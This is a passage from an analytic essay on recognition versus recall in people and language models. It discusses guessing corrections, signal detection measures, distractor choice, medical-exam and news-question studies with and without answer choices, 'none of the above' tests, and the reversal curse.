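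A second experiment from the same laboratory shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of correction. Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson (1969), in *Recognition vs. Recall*, had eleven students learn nonsense syllables, each paired with a digit from 1 to 9. Each test showed a syllable, and students either recalled its digit unaided or chose between two digits. On one list the students did not know which kind of test to expect, but their scores were no different. The difference between recall and recognition must therefore have arisen at the test rather than from different ways of studying.

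After the usual guessing correction, the students did better at recognition. When the researchers converted the same data to d', treating recall as a choice among nine digits, the students did better at recall. The researchers had expected d' to narrow the difference and called the reversal "completely surprising". They illustrate the reversal with scores of 80% on two choices and 60% on nine.

A third possible scale is the amount of information in the answers, measured in bits. A correct choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a correct choice among m carries log₂ m. If people make mistakes, and these fall evenly on the wrong options, the average information per answer is

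log₂ m + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(m − 1)).

Applied to the same two scores, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Recognition (2 choices) | Recall (9 digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Corrected for guessing | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| d' | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Bits per answer | 0.28 | 1.00 |

R. Davis, N. S. Sutherland and B. R. Judd studied recognition and recall in terms of information in their 1961 paper, *Information content in recognition and recall*. Tulving cites their work to support the view that recognition scores are higher partly because people choose from fewer alternatives. The other reason he gives is that identifying an item takes less retained information than reproducing it. He writes that when experimenters equate both the number of alternatives and the information needed, the two tests should give the same estimate of how much people remember,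 and sometimes do.

Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson conclude that asking which format is superior is "meaningless until the correction for guessing is specified and defended". Defending a correction requires a theory of what people store. The guessing correction is right if they store either the whole answer or nothing, but wrong if they often store something like "it was a high number", which is enough to choose between 2 and 8 but not to recall the 8. From the second trial on, the students' correct answers took about a tenth of a second longer in recognition than in recall. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that recognition saves effort, but recall required little searching with only nine digits to consider, and reading two options takes time.

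General-knowledge questions, unlike digits and letters, have no known number of possible answers. The older adults in Coane and Umanath's study scored 59% with four choices, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.1 if all the questions are treated as equally hard. The group without choices scored 33%. Someone with a d' of 1.1 would also score 33% if each open question amounted to a choice among about 13 equally tempting answers. The only reason to pick 13 is that it makes the two scores agree, though the number is not absurd. Without an independent estimate of how many competing answers each question has, a single d' can fit almost any pair of scores in which recall is lower. The same is true of language models, which also tend to lose accuracy when the answer choices are removed.

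### Banana or London

The formulas so far treat all wrong answers as alike, but d' depends on which right and wrong items are tested, and whoever writes the test chooses the wrong ones. Take Davidson and colleagues' two wrong candidates for the capital of France, and suppose that "Banana" has an average strength of 0, "London" 1.5 and "Paris" 3. A model with its threshold at 2 will accept Paris 84% of the time, London 31% and Banana 2%. Its balanced accuracy is 77% with London as the wrong candidate and 91% with Banana. In this invented example, a researcher could add 14 points to the generation-verification gap by replacing London with Banana, without changing the model or its generation score.

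Besides similarity, the difficulty of a distractor depends on what else the person knows. On a question about the capital of France, someone who knows that London is the capital of the United Kingdom can reject it without knowing anything about France. If they can rule out Madrid and Rome in the same way, they can choose Paris by elimination, and the test will count this as recognition. Lyon and Marseille are harder to eliminate because they aren't capitals of other countries. The same person could therefore score low with French cities as distractors and high with foreign capitals, and both scores could be accurate measurements of their knowledge.

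No set of distractors is neutral, so the sensible choice depends on what the score is for. A test of whether a model can check another model's work should use wrong answers that such models actually give. If the question is the capital of France, those are likely to be much closer to London or Lyon than to Banana.

### What a theorem about errors guarantees

The choice of wrong answers also limits what one can conclude from the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. Its factor of two between the error rates in generation and classification looks like a mathematical version of the advantage of recognition. But they also prove a version for questions with exactly one right answer among m choices:

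generation error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/m) × lowest achievable classification error rate.

"Lowest achievable" here means the best that any model of the same type could do as a classifier. With two choices the factor is 1, so there is no guaranteed advantage. With four it is 1.5, and it approaches 2 as the number of choices grows. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the two before it. After "out of", it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. It can therefore do no better than chance at classifying the two endings, and it will generate the wrong one at least half the time.

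The general theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. This is unrealistic but harmless, since errors in real text would probably raise the model's error rate further. The theorem also assumes that, in the test's even mix of valid statements and errors, every possible error is equally likely to appear, while valid statements appear in proportion to their frequency in the training text. Finally, the model must be calibrated in a limited sense. The total probability it assigns to all statements above the threshold for counting as valid must match their actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training produces this calibration, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions just by rescaling. Later training, which turns the model into a chatbot, can undo this calibration.

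The theorem's main use is to predict errors in generation. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, it implies that if 20% of them appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong after the first stage of training.

The inequality also puts an upper limit on classification error. If the other terms are small, a model that makes errors in 10% of what it generates has a classification error rate of at most about 5%. This doesn't guarantee good verification, because the limit doesn't cover the model's own yes/no replies and holds only for errors drawn at random. Suppose a model confidently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the possible errors are 1,000 Australian towns, including Sydney. The classifier will reject 999 of them and accept Sydney. It will rarely be wrong on random draws, because Sydney comes up only once in a thousand,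 but Sydney will come up far more often among the wrong answers that people and other models actually give.

The inequality guarantees even less for a model that generates badly. If everything the model generates is wrong, the theorem shows only that its classification error rate is at most about 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin.

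## Language models with and without answer choices

The most direct way to compare recognition with recall in a language model is to ask it the same questions with and without answer choices. Medical exams suit this well because thousands of their questions are public and most of the answers are short. Models are much less accurate without the choices, and in a direct comparison their accuracy fell more than people's did. But the choices do more than help a model retrieve stored information, so only part of the drop is evidence about memory.

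### The same medical questions in two formats

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models from six developers on four public sets of medical questions. The models picked a letter when they could see the answer choices and wrote an answer when they could not. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them.

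These averages cover twelve of the models and the 2,576 questions, out of 3,076, that have four choices. The answer to each of the remaining 500 questions is yes, no or maybe, so hiding the choices removes little information. Including them would have reduced the loss from 31.3 points to 25.4. The other two models, which the researchers added to check the effect of size, lost 27 and 30 points.

The usual correction for guessing among four choices lowers the models' multiple-choice average from 82.3% to 76.4%, which leaves a loss of 25.5 points when the choices are removed. A calculation that attributes more of the score to guessing assumes that the models knew only the 50.9% of answers they could produce without choices. Blind guesses on the rest would have raised their score to 63.2%, still 19 points below their actual score. Guessing therefore explains at most 12 of the 31 points lost.

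| Model | With choices | Without choices | Loss | Loss after the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 32.9 |
| Mean of twelve models | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 25.5 |

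GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least of the twelve models, and MedGemma 4B, a small model specialized in medicine, lost the most. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, lost much more than GPT-5.6 Luna in raw scores but the same amount after the correction. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that each developer's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with choices and 13.4 without. They concluded that multiple-choice tests make small models look closer to large ones than they are. That is true of the raw scores, but the correction raises the 10.1-point lead to 13.5, so lucky guesses account for the whole difference between the leads with and without choices.

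Signal detection theory can reproduce both averages without assuming that the models had better access to their knowledge in one format. A d' of 2.0 gives 82% with four choices, and 51% if each open question amounts to a choice among about 27 equally tempting answers. As with Coane and Umanath's results, the only support for the figure of 27 is that it fits the averages.

### Why the measured loss may be too large

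A computer can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but grading a free answer requires judging whether it means the same as the official one. Recall looks worse than it is if the grader rejects good answers, and better if it accepts bad ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal had an independent licensed veterinarian review 50 of the judge model's verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections, and called the other, an acceptance, borderline. With so few rejections reviewed, as many as 11% of all rejections could still be wrong (at the 95% confidence level), which would account for five or six points of the loss.

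Other studies have found grading less reliable. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians who graded free answers to clinical questions agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The best judge model agreed with the physicians' consensus about as well as an individual physician did. However, four of the five models that graded their own answers gave them higher grades than unrelated models did. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, switching judges changed the score for the same answers by up to 12 points.

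Some questions also stop making sense without their choices. One of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions asks only for "the true statement" about a particular molar. Another asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The official answer is CRISPR, but any other gene-editing tool would also be a correct answer to the open version. Both questions come from MedMCQA, the dataset with the largest average drop (36 points, against 29 and 28 on the other two).

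The models may also have reasoned less on the open questions. Across the twelve models, a multiple-choice question used about 2,200 tokens on average and an open one about 700. These totals include the prompts, which may have differed in length, but four short answer choices can't add 1,500 tokens. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had its thinking mode on for the multiple-choice test, used about 5,700 tokens per question there and about 530 without choices. Its score also fell more than that of any other general-purpose model. Some of that drop probably comes from shorter reasoning rather than from having no answer to recognize.

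### How much people lose

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of free-response medical questions each paired with a multiple-choice version, and tested models and people in both formats. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B) scored an average of 39.4 percentage points lower without the choices, and people scored 22.3 points lower. The human drop is close to the 26-point difference between Coane and Umanath's two groups of older adults.

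These are raw differences, and the models are several generations old. The newer models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study lost less accuracy without answer choices, but they were tested on a different mix of questions. Still, if models lose more than people on the same questions, similarity to human memory can't fully explain the loss. Open recall may be unusually hard for models, or models may be better than people at exploiting a list of choices.

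Medical educators call the second possibility cueing and have studied it in students. In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, medical students answered the same questions with and without choices. Students who took the open version first typically got about 20% of the questions wrong without choices and then right with them. Some of these successes would have been lucky guesses. Among students who took the multiple-choice version first, this happened on only 4% of the questions in one test and 8% in another, presumably because they remembered the answers they had just seen. A model given the two versions in separate conversations has no such memory, so the order can't distort its results.

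Educators disagree about how much cueing matters. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) object in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* that doctors in practice have no list of answers to choose from. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites an older review's conclusion that the format affects what a test measures less than people tend to assume. The two positions are compatible, because removing the choices can lower everyone's score without changing how they rank.

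### Chatbots that can search the web

Models lose accuracy without choices even when they don't have to rely on memory. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about details in same-day BBC News reports in six languages. All six could search the web, and their training had ended before the events in the news. The researchers asked one day's questions both with five choices and without any. Accuracy was 86.9% with choices and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three judge models graded the answers. All three gave the same grade to 95% of the answers, so grading is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

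Gemini 3 Pro lost the least without answer choices, 11 points, though it was tested on a smaller set of 100 questions. Grok 4 lost 13 points, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, lost 22. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. Corrected for guessing, the average loss was about 13 points.

Most of this loss can't come from difficulty retrieving stored facts, because the answers were on the web. The choices probably helped the chatbots search. Many of their errors came from finding a source on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources put it at 10–12%. A chatbot has reason to keep looking if the figure it finds isn't among the choices, but it gets no such warning with an open question.

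With web search switched off, the chatbots still chose correctly on 51% to 61% of questions, when guessing would give 20%. Corrected for guessing, these scores would imply that the chatbots knew 39% to 51% of the answers. They may have learned some of these in training, since a few questions about the day's news depended on older facts, such as the date a district of Ankara was created. But they can't have remembered events that happened after their training ended, so on those questions they must have worked out which option was most plausible, which the correction counts as knowing the answer.

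### What a list of choices supplies

A list of choices can help a language model in at least four ways. The right answer may serve as a memory cue, bringing back a fact that the question alone did not. The model also has to consider only the answers on the list. The list shows what kind of answer is expected. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" could call for a country, a city or a street, but a list of cities makes clear that the answer should be a city. Finally, the choices may contain surface clues, such as a right answer that is longer and more carefully phrased than the wrong ones. The argument from human memory is mainly about the memory cue.

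Surface clues are the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can hide the question and show only the choices. When Singh and colleagues did this, their three models scored an average of 6.7 points above chance, and GPT-4o got 37% right. That advantage is small compared with the 39 points the models lost in free response.

A model trained to exploit clues in the answer choices can score far above chance. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the choices alone. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge on which guessing would give 10%. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions have ten choices and usually depend on an image, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question. The choices therefore contain a lot of information about the answer, but a model that also sees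 the question may not use it.

*BenchMarker* (2026) found that when models can answer questions from the choices alone, they are also much more accurate on the full versions of those questions than on other questions. They may be using the same clues in both cases, or those questions may be easier. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, models that saw the question and choices but not the video kept about half of their usual accuracy. Some of that accuracy came from luck and some from knowing what usually happens in videos of that kind.

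The choices also reveal a good deal about the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The judge model accepted between 9% of the reconstructions (Llama 3.1 8B) and 27% (Qwen 3.7 Plus). The researchers meant this to test whether the models had seen the questions in training, since nobody could guess a specific clinical case by luck. But their own checks suggest that the models inferred most of the accepted reconstructions from the choices. Two runs of a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspected 120 of these reconstructions, and both judged that 107 followed from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

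They also gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked for the exact continuation. Naming a question's source exam did not bring the continuations closer to the original on average. The reconstructions are therefore better evidence that the choices convey what a question is about. But knowing the topic doesn't remove the difficulty of recall. On the questions the models could reconstruct, their accuracy still fell from 88% to 63% without the choices, compared with a fall from 81% to 48% on the others.

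Changing the number of options tests how a shorter list affects accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared questions with five and eleven options. On school mathematics problems, the extra options made no significant difference to GPT-4o or the Llama models, but they lowered a Gemma model's accuracy by up to 22 points. On simple reasoning about short stories, they significantly changed every model's accuracy and lowered Gemma's by up to 26 points. A model that works out the answer itself needs the list only to find the matching option, so extra options should matter less than they would for a half-remembered fact. The results are therefore little evidence of how much having fewer options helps memory.

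The memory cue is the hardest kind of help to isolate, because showing a model the right answer usually gives the model the other three kinds too. One way to isolate it is to show the right answer among many more alternatives. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives a model many questions at once and a single pool containing the options for all of them. A model that only needed to see the right answer should do about as well with the pool as with four choices, while one that relied on having few alternatives should do worse. Reverse questions are another way to look for a memory cue, because models can fail to produce a fact in one direction that they readily produce in the other.

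### When no option is right

Answering an ordinary multiple-choice question requires only a relative judgment about which option is best, while verification requires an absolute judgment about whether a single candidate is good enough. Researchers can test for this difference by replacing the right answer with "none of the above."

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, after replacing one answer choice with "none of the above". They used only questions with one definite answer, so that removing it left no acceptable alternative. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, accuracy fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer, the models scored about as well as they did on the original questions.

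The size of the drop depended on the subject. In their subject-by-subject analysis, Tam and colleagues found a drop of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. The paper's summary gives lower figures, 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, but the order is the same. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and see that it isn't among the options, whereas in business ethics it has to decide whether the most attractive option is good enough.

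People have similar trouble. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and others in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. This relative loss of about 32% is near the lower end of the range for the models. They also cite research on eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone out even when they should identify nobody.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced right answers with "None of the other answers" in MMLU and in a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. The researchers take the larger loss on the public questions as a sign that models had memorized some of them. The results for individual models varied enormously, as these scores on the English MMLU questions show:

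| Model | Original questions | "None of the other answers" is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two models built to reason before answering, lost the least accuracy overall. Newer models also tended to lose less than older ones, so the loss is probably smaller in current models than in these figures from early 2025.

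Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models answer from memory instead of reasoning. Response bias explains at least part of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored about 25% by guessing at random, so its score of 9% means it was avoiding the option. The researchers also suggest that models learn to do this because such options are seldom right in real exams. The option's wording affects scores too. In Tam and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini chose the option correctly 38% of the time when the wording was "Answer not found" and 49% when the wording was that none of the options was correct.

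Tam and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on questions of this kind. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was right doubled from 29% to 58%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. But when "none of the above" was wrong, accuracy fell from 64% to 55%, because the model had become more likely to choose it. The average of the two conditions rose from 46% to 56%, so the model's judgment on this mix of questions improved, but a test that only included questions where "none of the above" was right would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

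Even a model with no bias would lose accuracy on these questions. Suppose d' is 2.5, which gives 91% on ordinary four-choice questions, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, and the model accepts an option only if its strength is more than halfway from the average for wrong answers to the average for right ones. It will reject a given wrong option 89% of the time. To choose "none of the above" correctly, it has to reject all three wrong options, which it does only 72% of the time (0.894³). If "none of the above" replaces a wrong option instead, the model gets 87% right. This reproduces the pattern that Tam and colleagues found, and 19 of the 25 points that DeepSeek-V3 lost. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, but it casts doubt on their suggestion that models "lack the meta-cognitive ability" to reject every option.

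The imaginary model scores only 72% when it has to reject three wrong answers at once, but it would judge single candidates with a balanced accuracy of 89%. A model that scores poorly on "none of the above" questions may therefore still be better at checking one answer. A good score on ordinary multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model is good at checking, because those questions don't test how readily it accepts an answer.

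## Facts that language models recognize but fail to produce

When a model is less accurate without answer choices, the missing answers may still be in its parameters, or it may never have learned them. Calderon and colleagues created the WikiProfile tests to distinguish these cases. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact. They conclude that the strongest models store nearly all of the facts but often can't recall them.

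### Ten questions about one fact

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Applied to this fact, the ten tasks look like this:

| What it tests | Task | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Continue a Wikipedia passage about Oasis that stops just before "the Boardwalk" | 1 |
| Storage | Answer a question at the end of the same passage | 1 |
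| Recall, direct | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 2 |
| Recall, reverse | Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? | 2 |
| Recognition | The four recall questions again, each with four answer choices | 4 |

The answer to a direct question is the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and the answer to a reverse question is the earlier item. Each question has two versions, one with wording close to Wikipedia's and the other with wording more like an ordinary user's. On every task, the model passes if more than half of its gradable responses are correct.

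The storage tests are a kind of cued recall. The passage is typically about 100 words long and doesn't contain the answer, but it recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. Such a passage should be a good cue under Tulving and Thomson's principle that a cue works by matching what a person stored.

Wrong answers caused by badly written questions would look like failures of recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions, and the researchers discarded any fact with a question that seemed to have more than one right answer. They then checked by hand the 237 facts for which four leading models had each failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three errors, so faulty questions probably explain only a small part of the results.

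### Stored but not recalled

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either storage test, and as directly recalled if the model also passes all four recall questions without thinking.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Share of stored facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 10% | 69% |
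| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 0.5% | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because it is much easier to pass one test out of two than four out of four. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of passing any storage or recall test, always passes both versions of a question or neither, and has otherwise independent results. It would pass at least one storage test on 98% of the facts and all four recall questions on 72%. These are almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's scores, yet the hypothetical model is no worse at recall than at continuing a passage.

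Real results are probably not independent, because some facts are harder than others, and this reduces the effect of the definitions. Of the facts it stored, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 83%, both reverse questions on 74% and all four on 65%. Its failure rate was therefore 17% on the direct questions alone and 35% under the full definition, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. Calderon and colleagues found the same general pattern when they changed the pass mark for each question, but changing it doesn't remove the difference between needing one success and needing four.

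They also compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. So when the model failed on a rare fact, it had usually stored the fact but did not directly recall it.

It is less clear that rarity harms recall more than storage, because storage scores this close to 100% cannot differ by many percentage points. Rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones to be missing from storage (5.5% against 0.5%), but among stored facts, the model was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare one directly (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity also lowers storage more than recall on the z scale that psychologists use to calculate d' (by 0.98 against 0.68).

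In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models have much better access to the facts they store, in the sense that the share of stored facts they recall directly rises from 6% in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model. The share of all tested facts that a model stores but doesn't recall is also larger in the 27B model, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving its access to it. However, the 1B model stores so little that it has few facts it could fail to recall.

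Another way to look for stored facts is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to a right and a wrong answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, did this with 31 models. Some of the smaller models could name the right author for none or almost none of the 500 test books, but still gave the right author a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the parameters favor the right answer, but a model with no information would usually score between 46% and 54% on 500 books.

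Across all the models and six kinds of fact, no score fell below 50%. If the models had all been guessing, about half the scores would have been below 50%, so some of the models probably had relevant information. But a score near 50% can't show that any particular model did. Even a score well above 50% could come from a preference for common names, if the right answers tended to be more common than the wrong ones.

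### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that language models often fail at this. They trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which either all put the description first, as in this example, or all put the name first.

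When the description had come first in training, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts it had learned with the name first, it scored 50% in the order of the training text and zero in reverse. Larger models did no better in reverse than smaller ones, and adding other facts to the training data in both orders didn't help.

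The researchers found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a given celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given those same parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals.

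The usual explanation concerns training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training a model to predict the next token in "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but not predicting A from a context that contains B, which the reverse question requires. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

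People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment. The models seemed completely unable to use an invented fact in the other direction.

WikiProfile also tests recognition by giving models four answer choices. Without the choices, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. With them, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. They argue that if models did not have the association in both directions, reverse questions should be harder in either format.

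Random guessing doesn't explain this result. A model that guessed independently each time would have only about a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight responses right. A model that consistently leaned toward one of the four options would pass about a quarter of the questions by luck, but it would do so on direct and reverse questions alike.

The distractors are a more serious concern. Calderon and colleagues give the example of Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of a band called Friends Again. The reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with the three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong choices is Friends Again, which anyone can rule out without knowing the answer. The direct question asks for the bassist, and two of its wrong choices are former members of Friends Again, but ruling them out takes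 some knowledge of the band. If reverse questions generally have easier distractors, this could hide a disadvantage in recognizing their answers. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people, but matching the type does not make the distractors equally hard.

### The answer as a second cue

Even if the multiple-choice result is right, it doesn't follow that the model has learned the association in both directions. The answer choices could help a model that has learned it in only one:

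1. The training text mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk, so the model learns to get from "Oasis" to "the Boardwalk".
2. The open reverse question mentions only the Boardwalk. To answer it, the model needs to get from "the Boardwalk" to "Oasis", which it has learned poorly or not at all.
3. The multiple-choice question also mentions Oasis. The model can start from there and retrieve the Boardwalk in the direction it has learned.
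4. The Boardwalk matches the venue in the question. The other bands on the list lead to other venues or to none, so the model chooses Oasis.

On this explanation, the right answer serves as a second cue alongside the question. The model still has to retrieve something, but the extra cue makes retrieval easier. This is closer to Tulving and Thomson's account of human memory than to the idea that people can recognize something without searching their memory.

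The best evidence for the explanation comes from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained six chat models on invented facts of the same kind and tested them in both directions, with and without four answer choices. The averages across the six models are:

| Order in training | What the question asks for | Open question | Four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94% | 69% |
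| Name first | Name (reverse) | 2% | 72% |
| Description first | Name | 91% | 27% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 7% | 27% |

The scores in the two formats are not strictly comparable, because Lin and colleagues graded open answers by how many words of the right answer they contained, so some of the 7% may come from common words. But the differences are much too large for the grading to explain.

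When training put the name first, the models could almost never produce the name from the description, yet they picked it from four choices 72% of the time. The second-cue explanation predicts this pattern. It also predicts that the two multiple-choice scores for these facts will be similar, as they were (69% and 72%), because the model can use the same association from name to description in both cases.

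Berglund and colleagues' work provides evidence against the simpler explanation that choices help only by leaving fewer answers to consider. They prompted models with a description and found no significant difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random name from the training facts. In 11 of 12 training runs, the right name had a slightly lower average log-probability than the random one. If a model gives the right name no higher probability than a wrong one, cutting the list of alternatives to four won't help it. In Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice test, however, the names were part of the prompt, so the model could use them to retrieve descriptions. The two studies used different models, and Berglund and colleagues tested only 30 facts at a time, so a direct comparison on the same models would be more convincing.

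The results for facts that models learned with the description first are harder to explain. The models produced the right name for 91% of the descriptions, but did little better than chance when choosing from four names. They could have recalled the name as before and looked for it on the list. The analogy with human memory predicts the opposite result, and the failure is far more extreme than the one Tulving found in people, who failed to recognize about 10% of the words they could recall.

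Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models began with a name from the prompt between 71% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and type of question. Asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, one model wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, a wrong name from the list, and chose him. It had learned to get from the description to Uriah Hawthorne, but not from any name to a description, so when it started from a name, it couldn't recall the relevant fact and made one up.

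The written steps might not reflect how a model chooses when it answers immediately, so Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly different parts of the prompt influenced the choice inside the model. Names consistently had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers. This tendency was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three left the scores near chance, and training on multiple-choice questions helped only with the people who appeared in those questions.

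The experiments show that recognition can depend on the order in which a model learned a fact. They also rule out a simple explanation based on co-occurrence, because each name and its description appeared together in training whichever came first. The interpretation that models use the choices as cues is well supported for the models in these experiments. It is still a conjecture for the larger models in WikiProfile, which learned most facts from many texts and presumably often in both orders.

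WikiProfile can't easily test the conjecture because its reverse questions all ask for the item that comes first in the Wikipedia text, so the right choice should always work as a cue. A better test would include facts that the training text states only with the description first, and check whether models that can produce the name fail to recognize it.

A model trained to overcome the reversal curse may still store a fact separately in each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that improve reverse recall, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. They found that these methods worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the item that the reverse question asks for. The models' internal representations suggested that the two directions were stored as separate entries.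 If so, a model could learn to answer reverse questions without learning that the forward and reverse statements express the same fact.

The second-cue explanation predicts that a yes/no verification question will also help, since "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk?" includes both the band and the venue. But WikiProfile and the tests by Lin and colleagues always offered four choices, so neither shows how well a model can judge one candidate answer on its own.

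### Thinking as an aid to recall

Models can sometimes recover a fact by thinking, without seeing the answer. In WikiProfile, models built for thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but did not recall directly. With thinking, they also answered correctly on at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. These figures do not subtract the few facts that models lost through thinking.

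Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking improves models' answers. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right. It might also let the model work out the answer from other facts, or help it find the stored answer. The models built for thinking also became more consistent in giving the right answer, so more variety can't be the main reason. The Gemma models, which thought only because the researchers prompted them to, became less consistent, so variety may explain more of their gains.

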